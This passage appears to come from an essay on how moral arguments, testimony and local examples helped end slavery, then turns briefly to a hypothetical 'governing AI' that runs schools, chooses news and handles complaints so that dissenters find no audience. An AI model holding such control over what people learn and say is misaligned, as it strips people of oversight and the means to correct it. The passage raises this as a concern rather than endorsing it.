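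Good arguments can also be ignored for a long time. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, but slavery remained legal in parts of the world for more than 1,500 years afterward. The Germantown protest had little immediate effect, and Quakers in the Philadelphia region did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

Testimony can make an argument harder to ignore. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published an autobiography that described the crowded hold of a slave ship and the sale of family members to different owners. Many of his British readers had never seen either. Testimony can be mistaken or invented. Some historians doubt Equiano's account of his voyage because two records give his birthplace as South Carolina. But Alexander Falconbridge, a surgeon who had worked on slave ships, had described similar conditions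 a year earlier.

Abolitionists had more than argument and testimony to draw on, because slavery was never equally entrenched everywhere. In 1772 an English court ruled that the slaveholder who had brought James Somerset to England could not force him onto a ship to be sold abroad. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery. Abolitionists could point to places like these as evidence that a society could do without slavery. Enslaved people also fought back, and a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. We therefore can't tell from this history whether argument could have ended slavery if it had been equally accepted everywhere and no one had resisted.

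Dissent might be harder under a governing AI. If the AI ran the schools, chose what news people saw and answered their complaints, a dissenter might never find an audience. People would need ways to publish that the AI did not control. Even then, some victims could not testify, including infants, people who had died after their hospital closed, and residents who had adapted to the harm.

An argument can also give experimenters a reason to test something they would otherwise have overlooked. A child who asks why adults are allowed to go home after eight hours could prompt someone to propose a trial of a shorter school day.
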